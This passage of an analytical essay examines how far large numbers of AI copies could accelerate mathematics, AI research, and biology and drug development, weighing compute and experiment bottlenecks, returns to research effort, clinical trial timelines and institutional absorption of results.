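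Most of the other evidence has gaps that the mathematician Terence Tao listed in a 2026 lecture. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and they often leave out the cost. It is also unclear how much people guided the AI or how much of a solution was already in the literature. For example, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that each of OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 had cost less than $2,000 in tokens, but that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October release did include the number of attempts, though it gave the prompts for only ten results.

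Adamczewski and Bloom ran a controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom, who works on problems of the kind the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős liked to pose, picked 68 that were open in August 2026. Five AI systems tried each problem with no human help and a budget of $300, and had to give their answer in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four systems solved none. That difference is too small to show reliably which system is best. The results do suggest that most open problems were out of reach for the public models at that price, and that reporting only the successes makes the models look more capable than they are.

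The August results seem to have depended more on better models than on more copies. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, reported Alpöge's statement that Claude Fable, a model already on sale to the public, had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours. Reproducing a result is easier than finding it, because the solver knows that an answer exists and whether the statement is true or false. Still, mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for at least ten years, and two companies' models could solve several of them within a few days of each other. The likelier explanation seems to be that the models reached the necessary ability at about the same time, not that either company ran more copies.

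The companies also duplicated some of each other's work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had already solved one version of the Euler problem when OpenAI's agents were solving another. OpenAI says the two proofs differ a good deal, but the two groups still worked on nearly the same problem in the same few weeks.

A much larger number of copies would soon run short of well-known problems. By Chan and colleagues' estimate, OpenAI could run about 20 million copies if it used all its inference compute for mathematics, or 5,000 for each of the 4,000 problems it tried. How much the extra copies would help depends on whether the model had a small chance or no chance of solving the problems it failed. Retrying a few dozen of those problems with ten agents each, then a hundred each, would give some idea of which case is more common, and would probably cost less than the Navier–Stokes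 proof did.

### Solved problems and understanding

Mathematicians value famous conjectures partly as signs of what they don't understand. If a conjecture has gone unproved for fifty years, an idea is probably missing, and whoever proves it has usually had to find that idea. Counting solved problems is a good measure of progress only as long as solving them usually requires new ideas.

The mathematician David Bessis became known for proving a classical conjecture, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he says his real innovation was a pair of definitions that made such work possible and later appeared in a 700-page book. He would get credit for the conjecture in a ranking of open problems, but not for the definitions.

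Opinions differ on how many new ideas the October proofs contain. The proof about the zeta function includes a new sieve, a kind of tool for studying primes, but its stated main contribution is making two existing methods work together. Leech and colleagues quote one commentator who found "nothing much" original in it. Roman Sauer called two other solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Both used his own trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics, though he thought the two problems could hardly be further apart.

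Every copy of a model knows enough mathematics to carry a method between distant fields like that, which few people do. This is a large advantage over human specialists, but a single copy already has it, so adding more copies doesn't increase it.

A proof that only combines known methods can still be very useful to other mathematicians. Many theorems had been proved only on the assumption that certain zeros don't exist, and the October result removes that assumption. Four other papers in the same release already cite it. Another proof in the release, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results. So the agents' theorems are already being used to prove further theorems, as human ones are.

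Practical uses are further off. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of none that follow directly from the 372 results, even though they include a theoretically faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing. He expects some to appear once mathematicians understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere, unless people leave that to AI as well. An expert quoted in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* worries that people will learn less if machines solve the problems, and compares this to having machines lift your weights at the gym. Scientific American, in a report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), expected mathematicians to need months just to work through the October papers and find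 which contain important new ideas.

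## AI research and its need for computing power

Theory seldom predicts which changes will improve an AI model, so researchers usually have to train one and see whether it gets better, whereas mathematicians can test most ideas by thinking about them for longer. Each training run takes computing power, so millions of copies with good ideas may still have to wait for chips to test them. A speed-up would matter most in AI research, since it would make copies better and cheaper for every other science.

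### Copies and experiments on the same chips

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used a tenth of its research compute in 2024 for the final training runs of its models and the rest for experiments. AI copies now need some of the same chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it can't have been more than 1 percent at the start.

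A developer can have too many copies. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of copies and the number of experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, the developer does best to split them evenly between copies and experiments. Compared with that split, giving 90 percent of the chips to copies allows 1.8 times as many copies but only a fifth as many experiments, and research goes 40 percent slower. How realistic this is depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

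### Thirty copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much thinking in total. In this scenario, the company had enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for training and experiments kept growing at the usual rate.

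The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were. Those guesses imply an elasticity between 0.10 and 0.44. The elasticity for copies alone would probably be lower, because half of the increase (in multiplicative terms) comes from speed, which also helps with serial work.

Most of them said the main limit was the time and computing power that experiments take. One said experiments at their company already had to wait for chips. The copies would help most with small experiments, where writing the code takes longer than running it. Large experiments would gain less, since researchers usually remove the bugs at a small scale first. But some methods work only at a large scale. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2.

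The researchers disagreed about whether the copies would choose better experiments. One thought good researchers already choose well and noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so copies that picked those more often could achieve a lot with the same chips. Some work, such as adapting a finished model to a special task or writing better instructions for it, needs little computing. One researcher would have had most of the copies write training data for the next model.

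These are guesses by five people from the interviewers' own networks, who probably expect faster progress than most AI researchers do. The five made their guesses in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research.

Measured by tokens, some researchers now have nearly that much help. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that coding agents for AI researchers cost up to $23,000 a day per person. At $50 per million tokens, the price used in the cost estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof, this would buy 460 million tokens a day. By Chan and colleagues' conversion, that would equal about 900 days of a researcher's work. Much of an agent's bill pays for rereading earlier material, so the amount of new thinking is far smaller.

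A more recent disagreement is about smaller gains. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as it had observed. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, so doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40-fold. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, doubts this and guesses that AI progress would double if staff worked about 5 times as fast. The 40-fold figure implies an elasticity of 0.19, and the 5-fold figure implies 0.43. Both are within the range of the interviews.

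### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The dispute here is about σ, the elasticity of substitution, between thinking and experimental compute. If σ is below 1, a shortage of chips limits how fast research can go, however many AI copies there are. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson works out a case where σ is about 0.83 and unlimited superintelligent labour makes AI software improve about 30 times as fast. If thinking and compute start out equally important, a σ of 0.5 lowers that limit from about 30 times to 2 times.

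*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ, a measure of how easily compute can replace researchers. It uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If compute can easily replace people, the companies should have responded by buying far more of it per employee.

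They did, and this gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1. Whitfill and Wu then counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, because realistic tests of new methods may have to grow with the largest models. They estimated how many such experiments each company could run by dividing its research compute by the compute of its main training runs. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace experiments.

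The answers are opposite because the price of an arithmetic operation fell while the price of a near-full-size experiment rose. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run becomes a hundred times larger, an experiment at a fixed fraction of that size costs ten times as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. This could mean that they replaced people with chips as computing got cheaper, or that they paid whatever experiments cost as the price rose, because people couldn't replace the experiments.

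Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the data on research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. On the other hand, σ changed completely when they took the size of training runs into account, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

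One reply to the pessimistic estimate is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies and twice as many experiments of a given kind, so the number of experiments keeps pace with the number of copies. This reply fails if researchers have to test their ideas on models near the frontier, because the same software also lets the company train a more powerful frontier model, and the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

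The copies could still learn more from small experiments. A team that can predict full-scale results from models a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many tests. A constant gain of this kind wouldn't change σ, but copies that kept getting better at such predictions could keep getting more from the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, though small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and nobody seems to know whether σ is above or below 1.

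Chips may not be the main limit on today's agents. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could find a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the original technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and their best attempt achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement. The test covered only one technique, so it doesn't show how often agents would fail on others. Still, more chips would probably not have helped agents that lacked the right idea.

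### Returns to research effort

If experiments didn't limit progress, the outcome would depend on the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, *r*. In the long run, doubling research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^*r*, so fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating only if *r* is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Doubling the effort makes software 2.3 times as efficient if *r* is 1.2, and 3.7 times as efficient if it is 1.9. But the 90 percent intervals are wide, with the widest running from 0.38 to 2.71, and two of the three include values below 1.

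The estimates also depend on stand-ins for things that nobody measured. Ho and Whitfill counted people who published papers as the research workforce, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas were useful. They measured how much computing it takes to train a model to a given level, but the number of copies depends on how much it takes to run one. The growth of computing power over those years probably makes *r* look too high, but other omissions, such as improvements to models after their main training, could make it look too low.

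The best data come from computer chess, because the developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, measure the gain from each change they accept. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates a value of 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. At 0.83, doubling the effort makes the program only 1.8 times as efficient, slightly too little to keep progress from slowing. The paper measures effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes, so this figure already includes the growth of experiments. All of these values are high compared with the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy. But these values and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 are too close to 1 to show whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips.

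### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues work out how useful AI would have to be to its developers for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

In their calculation, research effort and software efficiency have each been tripling every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort again, so each point must increase effort by roughly 15 percent.

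Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity actually rose by about 9 percent per point. They start in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent and studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. By the time of Opus 4.8, the company's models had gained 16 points. In a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, which is equivalent to a compounded increase of about 9 percent for each of the 16 points. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make staff about nine times as productive.

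The true figure for those years is probably below 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain. Also, people who do their own tasks four times as fast don't produce four times as much research if experiments take as long as before. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

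However, 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and each point has probably become more valuable as the models improved. The threshold is also uncertain, since one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. So the calculation is some evidence, but not strong evidence, that AI progress wasn't sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026.

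Counting code instead of asking people gives a higher estimate. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that were an eightfold gain in productivity, it would come to about 14 percent per point, close to the threshold. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if Amdahl's law held and coding took half of the time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase suggests that engineers now use code in place of other work, for example by trying many more ideas for each one that succeeds. The additional code would then be worth less per line than the old.

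### Narrow and broad capabilities

Faster AI research might not speed up progress in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so AI could keep getting better at optimising its own software while improving much more slowly at work where success is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, mostly in software, games and mathematics.

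The speedup might also be short. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the computing power for training, training can become at most twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends once the easy improvements have been made.

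Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that copies working alone in a data centre could not become good at most other jobs, because they would have nothing to practise on. The internet is full of working code, but for most jobs it has only descriptions and advice. If the copies made up their own practice tasks, they couldn't tell whether success on them meant anything. Reed notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass one well-known automated test.

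The copies might instead invent a way of learning from very few examples, and then learn each job by doing it. Reed doubts that they could recognise such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible. The objection is also weaker for a company whose models already work in many businesses, if its customers let it learn from the results. But if Reed is right, how soon the copies become useful to other sciences would depend partly on how fast they can get real data from those sciences, which more copies wouldn't speed up.

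### What the AI companies report about themselves

In 2026 the leading companies began to publish evidence of their own speed-up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers AI research as a whole, and Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives some of its figures. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports a different account, given a month later by Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) records the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its main training. METR analysed that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026).

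| Source | What it measures | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cited by Chan and colleagues | Research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | Rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026 |
| OpenAI, reported by Udinmwen | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents complete alone | 46 percent |
| Google, October | The pace of AI research from start to finish | No significant speed-up; about 88 percent of code changes still need a person to steer or contribute |
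| Kavukcuoglu, November | His view of what caused recent gains | AI's help in building its successors was a major factor |
| OpenAI's loss record, analysed by METR | How well base models predict OpenAI's own code | Loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 |

The figures from Anthropic and on OpenAI's agents measure how much work AI does, while Google's main finding is about how much faster the whole process goes. AI can take on much more of the work without speeding up the process much. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research work would go 1.35 times as fast. At the elasticity of 0.43 implied by Redwood Research's guess, AI progress would then be only about 14 percent faster, which would be hard to see in a capability index. The real effect could be larger because AI also helps with the other 74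 percent, but people may spend some of the time they save on supervising.

Agents' performance also varies by task. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at about 75 percent of complex programming tasks in the software that runs its models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research, which includes deciding what to try. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than Anthropic's researchers in 64 percent of comparisons of such decisions, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. Choosing a good next step is easier than finding a new technique, so this result doesn't conflict with the agents' poor results in Owen and Bye's test.

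Google's two accounts are harder to reconcile. According to Decrypt, Google's capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in its organisation. Kavukcuoglu gave his account after Google had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. AI can help a company debug and release models faster without speeding up the discovery of better methods. AI could also be a major factor while progress stays on trend. If ideas get harder to find, even steady progress takes more effort every year, and AI may now do work that would otherwise have required new staff. Still, Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, and the head of a laboratory has an interest in describing its progress as self-reinforcing.

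OpenAI's loss record is the strongest sign of an acceleration in this evidence, but it covers the narrowest part of the process. It tracks one company's base models on one kind of text and leaves out everything a model learns in later training. METR notes that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of training runs, would suggest a slowdown, so something other than routine growth in computing power has probably changed. AI's contribution to research may explain the acceleration, but so could better training data or a few important human ideas. The timing fits the rapid growth of coding agents at OpenAI, though that alone is weak evidence.

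AI progress has sped up before without AI systems doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, when AI agents could do little research on their own. Outside evaluators may find the next change in pace harder to detect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

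Measuring how much the copies contribute requires knowing how companies divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the agents' share of that spending. They propose that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the results, which would be expensive with people but cheaper with AI copies. A company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

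## Laboratory experiments and clinical trials

Human cells divide about once a day, so growing a million from a single cell takes 20 rounds of division, or nearly three weeks, however many AI copies work on the experiment. Biologists can't buy faster human cells, whereas a developer that runs short of chips for AI experiments can buy more, and newer chips are faster.

### Cells, hands and missing data

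In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty of the science publisher Asimov Press argues that the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Laboratories usually copy the DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes. Using a salt-marsh bacterium that divides more than twice as fast could shorten the process. Studies of Alzheimer's disease are much harder to speed up because the disease develops over decades.

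Experiments also need people and money. The United States has a little over 500,000 life science researchers. If 20 million AI copies, the number OpenAI could perhaps run, each designed one experiment a day, that would be about 40 designs a day per researcher. A synthetic gene for one human protein costs several hundred dollars. If each design needed one gene at $300, the genes alone would cost $6 billion a day. McCarty notes that the price of making DNA stopped falling around 2020.

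The copies can't replace most of these experiments by reasoning, because too little is known about cells. If someone moves a gene from a plant into *E. coli*, nobody can tell without trying it whether the bacterium will make a working protein. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed normal.

### A century of biology in ten years

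In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts that scientific progress is limited by the speed of the physical world, the shortage of good data, the complexity of living things, human constraints such as the rules for clinical trials, and the laws of physics. Yet he predicts that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

He reconciles the two by looking at where progress in biology comes from. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of this progress, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent, because a few people make most of them and many could have come years earlier. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different groups could pursue them at the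 same time.

Experiments add a delay that no amount of intelligence can remove. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent if every project has a minimum length and a great many can run at once. If a discovery takes three years of laboratory work, the first year yields nothing, but a decade allows three rounds of projects, each with as many as the laboratories can hold. He also expects AI to eventually get around some of the limits, for example by developing cell tests that replace animal experiments.

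His evidence for the tenfold figure can be explained in other ways. People who make several great discoveries often have unusually good laboratories as well as unusual talent. His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which biologists had known of since the 1980s but didn't use to edit genes for another 25 years. Part of that delay was a wait for data, because no experiment showed CRISPR working as a bacterial immune system until 2007. Running ten times as many projects at once also takes far more laboratory space and staff, which thinking alone doesn't supply.

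### A drug from idea to approval

Drug development shows how much time each step of research takes. Researchers first look for a molecule that acts on the disease, then test it in cells and animals (preclinical work). Phase 1 trials mainly check whether the drug is safe in people, Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works and for the right dose, and Phase 3 trials test it in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the results.

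The first two durations below come from The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process*, and the others from an analysis cited by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

| Stage | Typical years |
|---|---|
| Discovery | 6 |
| Preclinical work | 2.5 |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 |
| Total | 19 |

If AI made only discovery instant, the total time would fall from 19 years to 13, or by about a third. If preclinical work also became instant, the total would still be 10.5 years. The Scientist gives shorter times for the trials, four to seven years in all, and with those figures instant discovery would cut the total by 35 to 48 percent.

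Trials have not been getting steadily shorter. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade magazine, reports that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The 10-year figure is a median from the health-data company IQVIA. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) attributes the length of development to slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between them. Enrolling patients took a median of more than 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026).

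These figures measure how long one drug takes, not how many drugs arrive each year. If AI copies found ten times as many good candidates and every candidate got its trials, ten times as many drugs would reach patients, starting about ten years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought make the same point about research in general, that a fixed lag would delay a century of progress in a decade but not prevent it. The lag still matters a good deal in medicine, because with ten years of trials, a drug that AI discovered at the start of Amodei's decade would reach patients only around the end of it.

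### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, finding the candidate took 18 months, and it took 30 months to get from the start of the search for a target to the end of the first safety trials. Getting that far typically takes nearly 11 years.

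Progress was slower once the drug had to be tested in patients. GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* reported on the next trial, which began in China in April 2023, enrolled 71 patients, and measured the effect after 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of Phase 3 in July 2026, and the first patient received a dose on September 9, almost three and a half years after the 71-patient trial began. It took that long even though the company skipped the usual larger Phase 2 trial before Phase 3 in China, a plan reported in Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*.

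The new trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. If enrolment takes 16 months, treating the last patient takes a year and the review takes 1.3 years, approval would come about 3.6 years after the first dose. The trial's lead investigator also expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which means late 2029 or 2030.

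| | Typical | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Start of discovery to end of Phase 1 | 10.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Start of Phase 2 to approval | 8.2 years | 6.4 to 7.4 years (expected) |

Nearly all of the saving came before Phase 2, and skipping a trial probably explains most of the rest. Eight years is a generous estimate of what AI saved, because it compares one of the field's fastest projects with an average. The drug could still fail. Patients on the highest once-daily dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity while those on a placebo lost 20, but the groups had only 18 and 17 patients respectively.

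### Predictions in place of experiments

AlphaFold is the best example of computing that replaced laboratory work. Forethought estimates that experimental methods would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match one year of its output. That is about 1,500 hours for each of the roughly 200 million protein structures it has predicted. But nobody would have paid to determine most of those structures by experiment, so biology didn't advance by 80 years. The predictions also leave out some properties that matter for drugs.

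Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite a study which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold arrived, because the work had moved from finding protein structures to checking and interpreting AlphaFold's predictions.

Simulation has had a similar problem in materials science. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that searches for porous materials that can capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the materials it picked would bind the gas properly, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that they had wanted to try out better methods and hadn't claimed to have found the right materials.

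Biologists would gain most from a virtual cell, a simulation of a cell accurate enough to experiment on. More than a hundred scientists are working on one, but McCarty argues that they first need much better measurements of how real cells change over time. Building a virtual cell therefore requires more laboratory work now, though it might eventually save a great deal.

AI copies can help sooner by choosing better experiments. In the model Agrawal and colleagues use, a laboratory tests candidate molecules one after another until one works. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, this takes a thousand tests on average, but only ten if AI raises the chance to one in ten. Choosing experiments is probably the best use for millions of copies when laboratory time is scarce, and Forethought thinks it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing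 the most useful ones. The gain is limited because even a perfect choice needs one test, which takes as long as before.

Robots could add to the labor available in laboratories and, like AI agents, work around the clock. Agrawal and colleagues describe automated laboratories that already make and test new materials quickly. McCarty doubts that robots will take over most biology soon, because experiments so often go wrong for odd reasons. He quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose group took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was spoiling one of its reactions. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily film.

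### Shorter trials and fewer failures

Amodei argues that trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. If AI finds drugs that work very well, he expects each to take about a year from start to finish.

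The vaccines were a favourable case. Infections were so common that the difference between vaccine and placebo showed within months, and governments paid companies to overlap stages that they normally run one after another. In a slow disease such as pulmonary fibrosis, doctors have to wait for untreated patients to get worse before they can tell whether treated patients are doing better.

Regulators can also save time by accepting less evidence. AJMC (2026) reports that cancer drugs take a median of 7.9 years to reach patients in the United States, less than drugs in general. The researchers behind the figure attribute this partly to approvals based on a single main trial, and warn that some of those drugs may later have to leave the market.

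Some evidence suggests that AI-designed drugs fail less often. IQVIA (2026) found that 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies succeeded in Phase 1 over the latest three years, and called the benefit "tantalizing". But Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and success rates across the industry have stayed flat. A higher success rate wouldn't shorten any trial, but it would produce more drugs from the same clinics and patients. If one candidate in ten now gets through, raising that to one in five would double the number of new drugs.

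Running more trials at once is the closest thing medicine has to adding copies, but it soon runs into a shortage of patients. Testing ten rival drugs for pulmonary fibrosis, a fairly rare disease, in separate trials the size of rentosertib's would require 3,200 patients. If each trial gave half its patients a placebo, sharing one placebo group would cut this to 1,760. A hundred drugs would require 16,160 patients even with a shared group.

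### Fast fields and slow fields

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They expect AI to help most with design, in fields with a lot of data, so the gain in each field depends on how long the testing takes. Machine-learning researchers can run thousands of small experiments a day. In materials science the slow step is making the material, and in medicine it is the clinical trial. Theoretical physics is limited instead by having few surprising observations to learn from. The results OpenAI got from single prompts in October already contradict the paper's assumption that mathematicians will still supply the main ideas for proofs.

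In response to worries about slow fields, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, they say, fast enough advances in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could add up to a century's worth of progress in a decade.

The overall speedup depends on how one averages across fields. If half of all fields go 19 times as fast and the other half don't speed up, the ordinary average is 10 times. But if people need the results of both halves together, Amdahl's law applies, and the gain is only 1.9 times. Benjamin Jones gives health as an example. Any one of many organs can fail, so living much longer would take progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions.

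Forethought includes physical inputs in one version of its calculation. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7, which is labour's share of research spending, and gives equipment and physical work 0.3. If the physical inputs stay fixed, a tenfold speed-up then takes about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times. AI copies could easily supply that much if their number grew as Forethought expects. However, Forethought assumes here that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories (an elasticity of substitution of 1). If the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited thinking speeds up progress at most 2.5-fold with laboratory capacity fixed, and a tenfold speed-up also requires at least 6.5 times as much laboratory capacity.

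## How scientific institutions take up AI results

A new result speeds up science only when other people use it. Someone has to check it, publish it, understand it well enough to build on it, pay for the next step and put it into practice. Most of that work still falls to people in universities, journals, companies and government agencies, whose numbers grow by a few percent a year. If they can't keep up, AI copies could produce far more results without speeding up science much.

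### Five hundred times as many papers

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report that the number of scientific papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed by every measure they could find. They conclude that a shortage of papers isn't what limits progress, and compare AI tools that produce more papers to extra lanes on a highway where the delay comes from a toll booth.

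Their main example is geology. Before plate tectonics, geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no number of papers within that theory would have led to the same progress. The history only partly supports them. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, but most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century, until surveys of the ocean floor gave them strong evidence for it. More surveys would have helped, even though more papers about a cooling Earth would not have. A million AI copies might have thought of moving continents right away, but geologists would still have needed the surveys to believe them.

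Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that extra papers can do harm. Like Chu and Evans, they blame the crowding in large fields on readers' limited attention, which they say also makes unusual work risky for its authors. Universities add to the problem by judging researchers on how much they publish. Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting the particle named after him, said he wouldn't have been productive enough to get a job in modern academia.

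The strength of the argument depends on how one measures progress, and each measure has flaws. One study found that the number of disruptive papers stayed roughly constant as the total grew, but by its definition the AlphaFold paper isn't disruptive. In a survey, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from the early twentieth century about as highly as later ones, but the number of prizes is nearly fixed, so this comparison can't detect an increase in the number of great discoveries. The share of prizes that went to work from the preceding 20 years fell from 90 percent in 1970 to 50 percent in 2015. That could mean there were fewer recent breakthroughs, or that scientists made more prize-worthy discoveries than there were prizes, so winners waited longer.

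"Constant" progress can also mean growth at a steady rate. Technology that improves by 1.25 percent a year, the rate used in earlier calculations, becomes about four times as advanced in 115 years. That is still far less than 500-fold, so there is good evidence that progress has grown much more slowly than the number of papers. The evidence on whether the papers themselves caused the slowdown is much weaker. Ideas may have become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains at most part of the slowdown, because new fields such as genetics keep providing easy problems.

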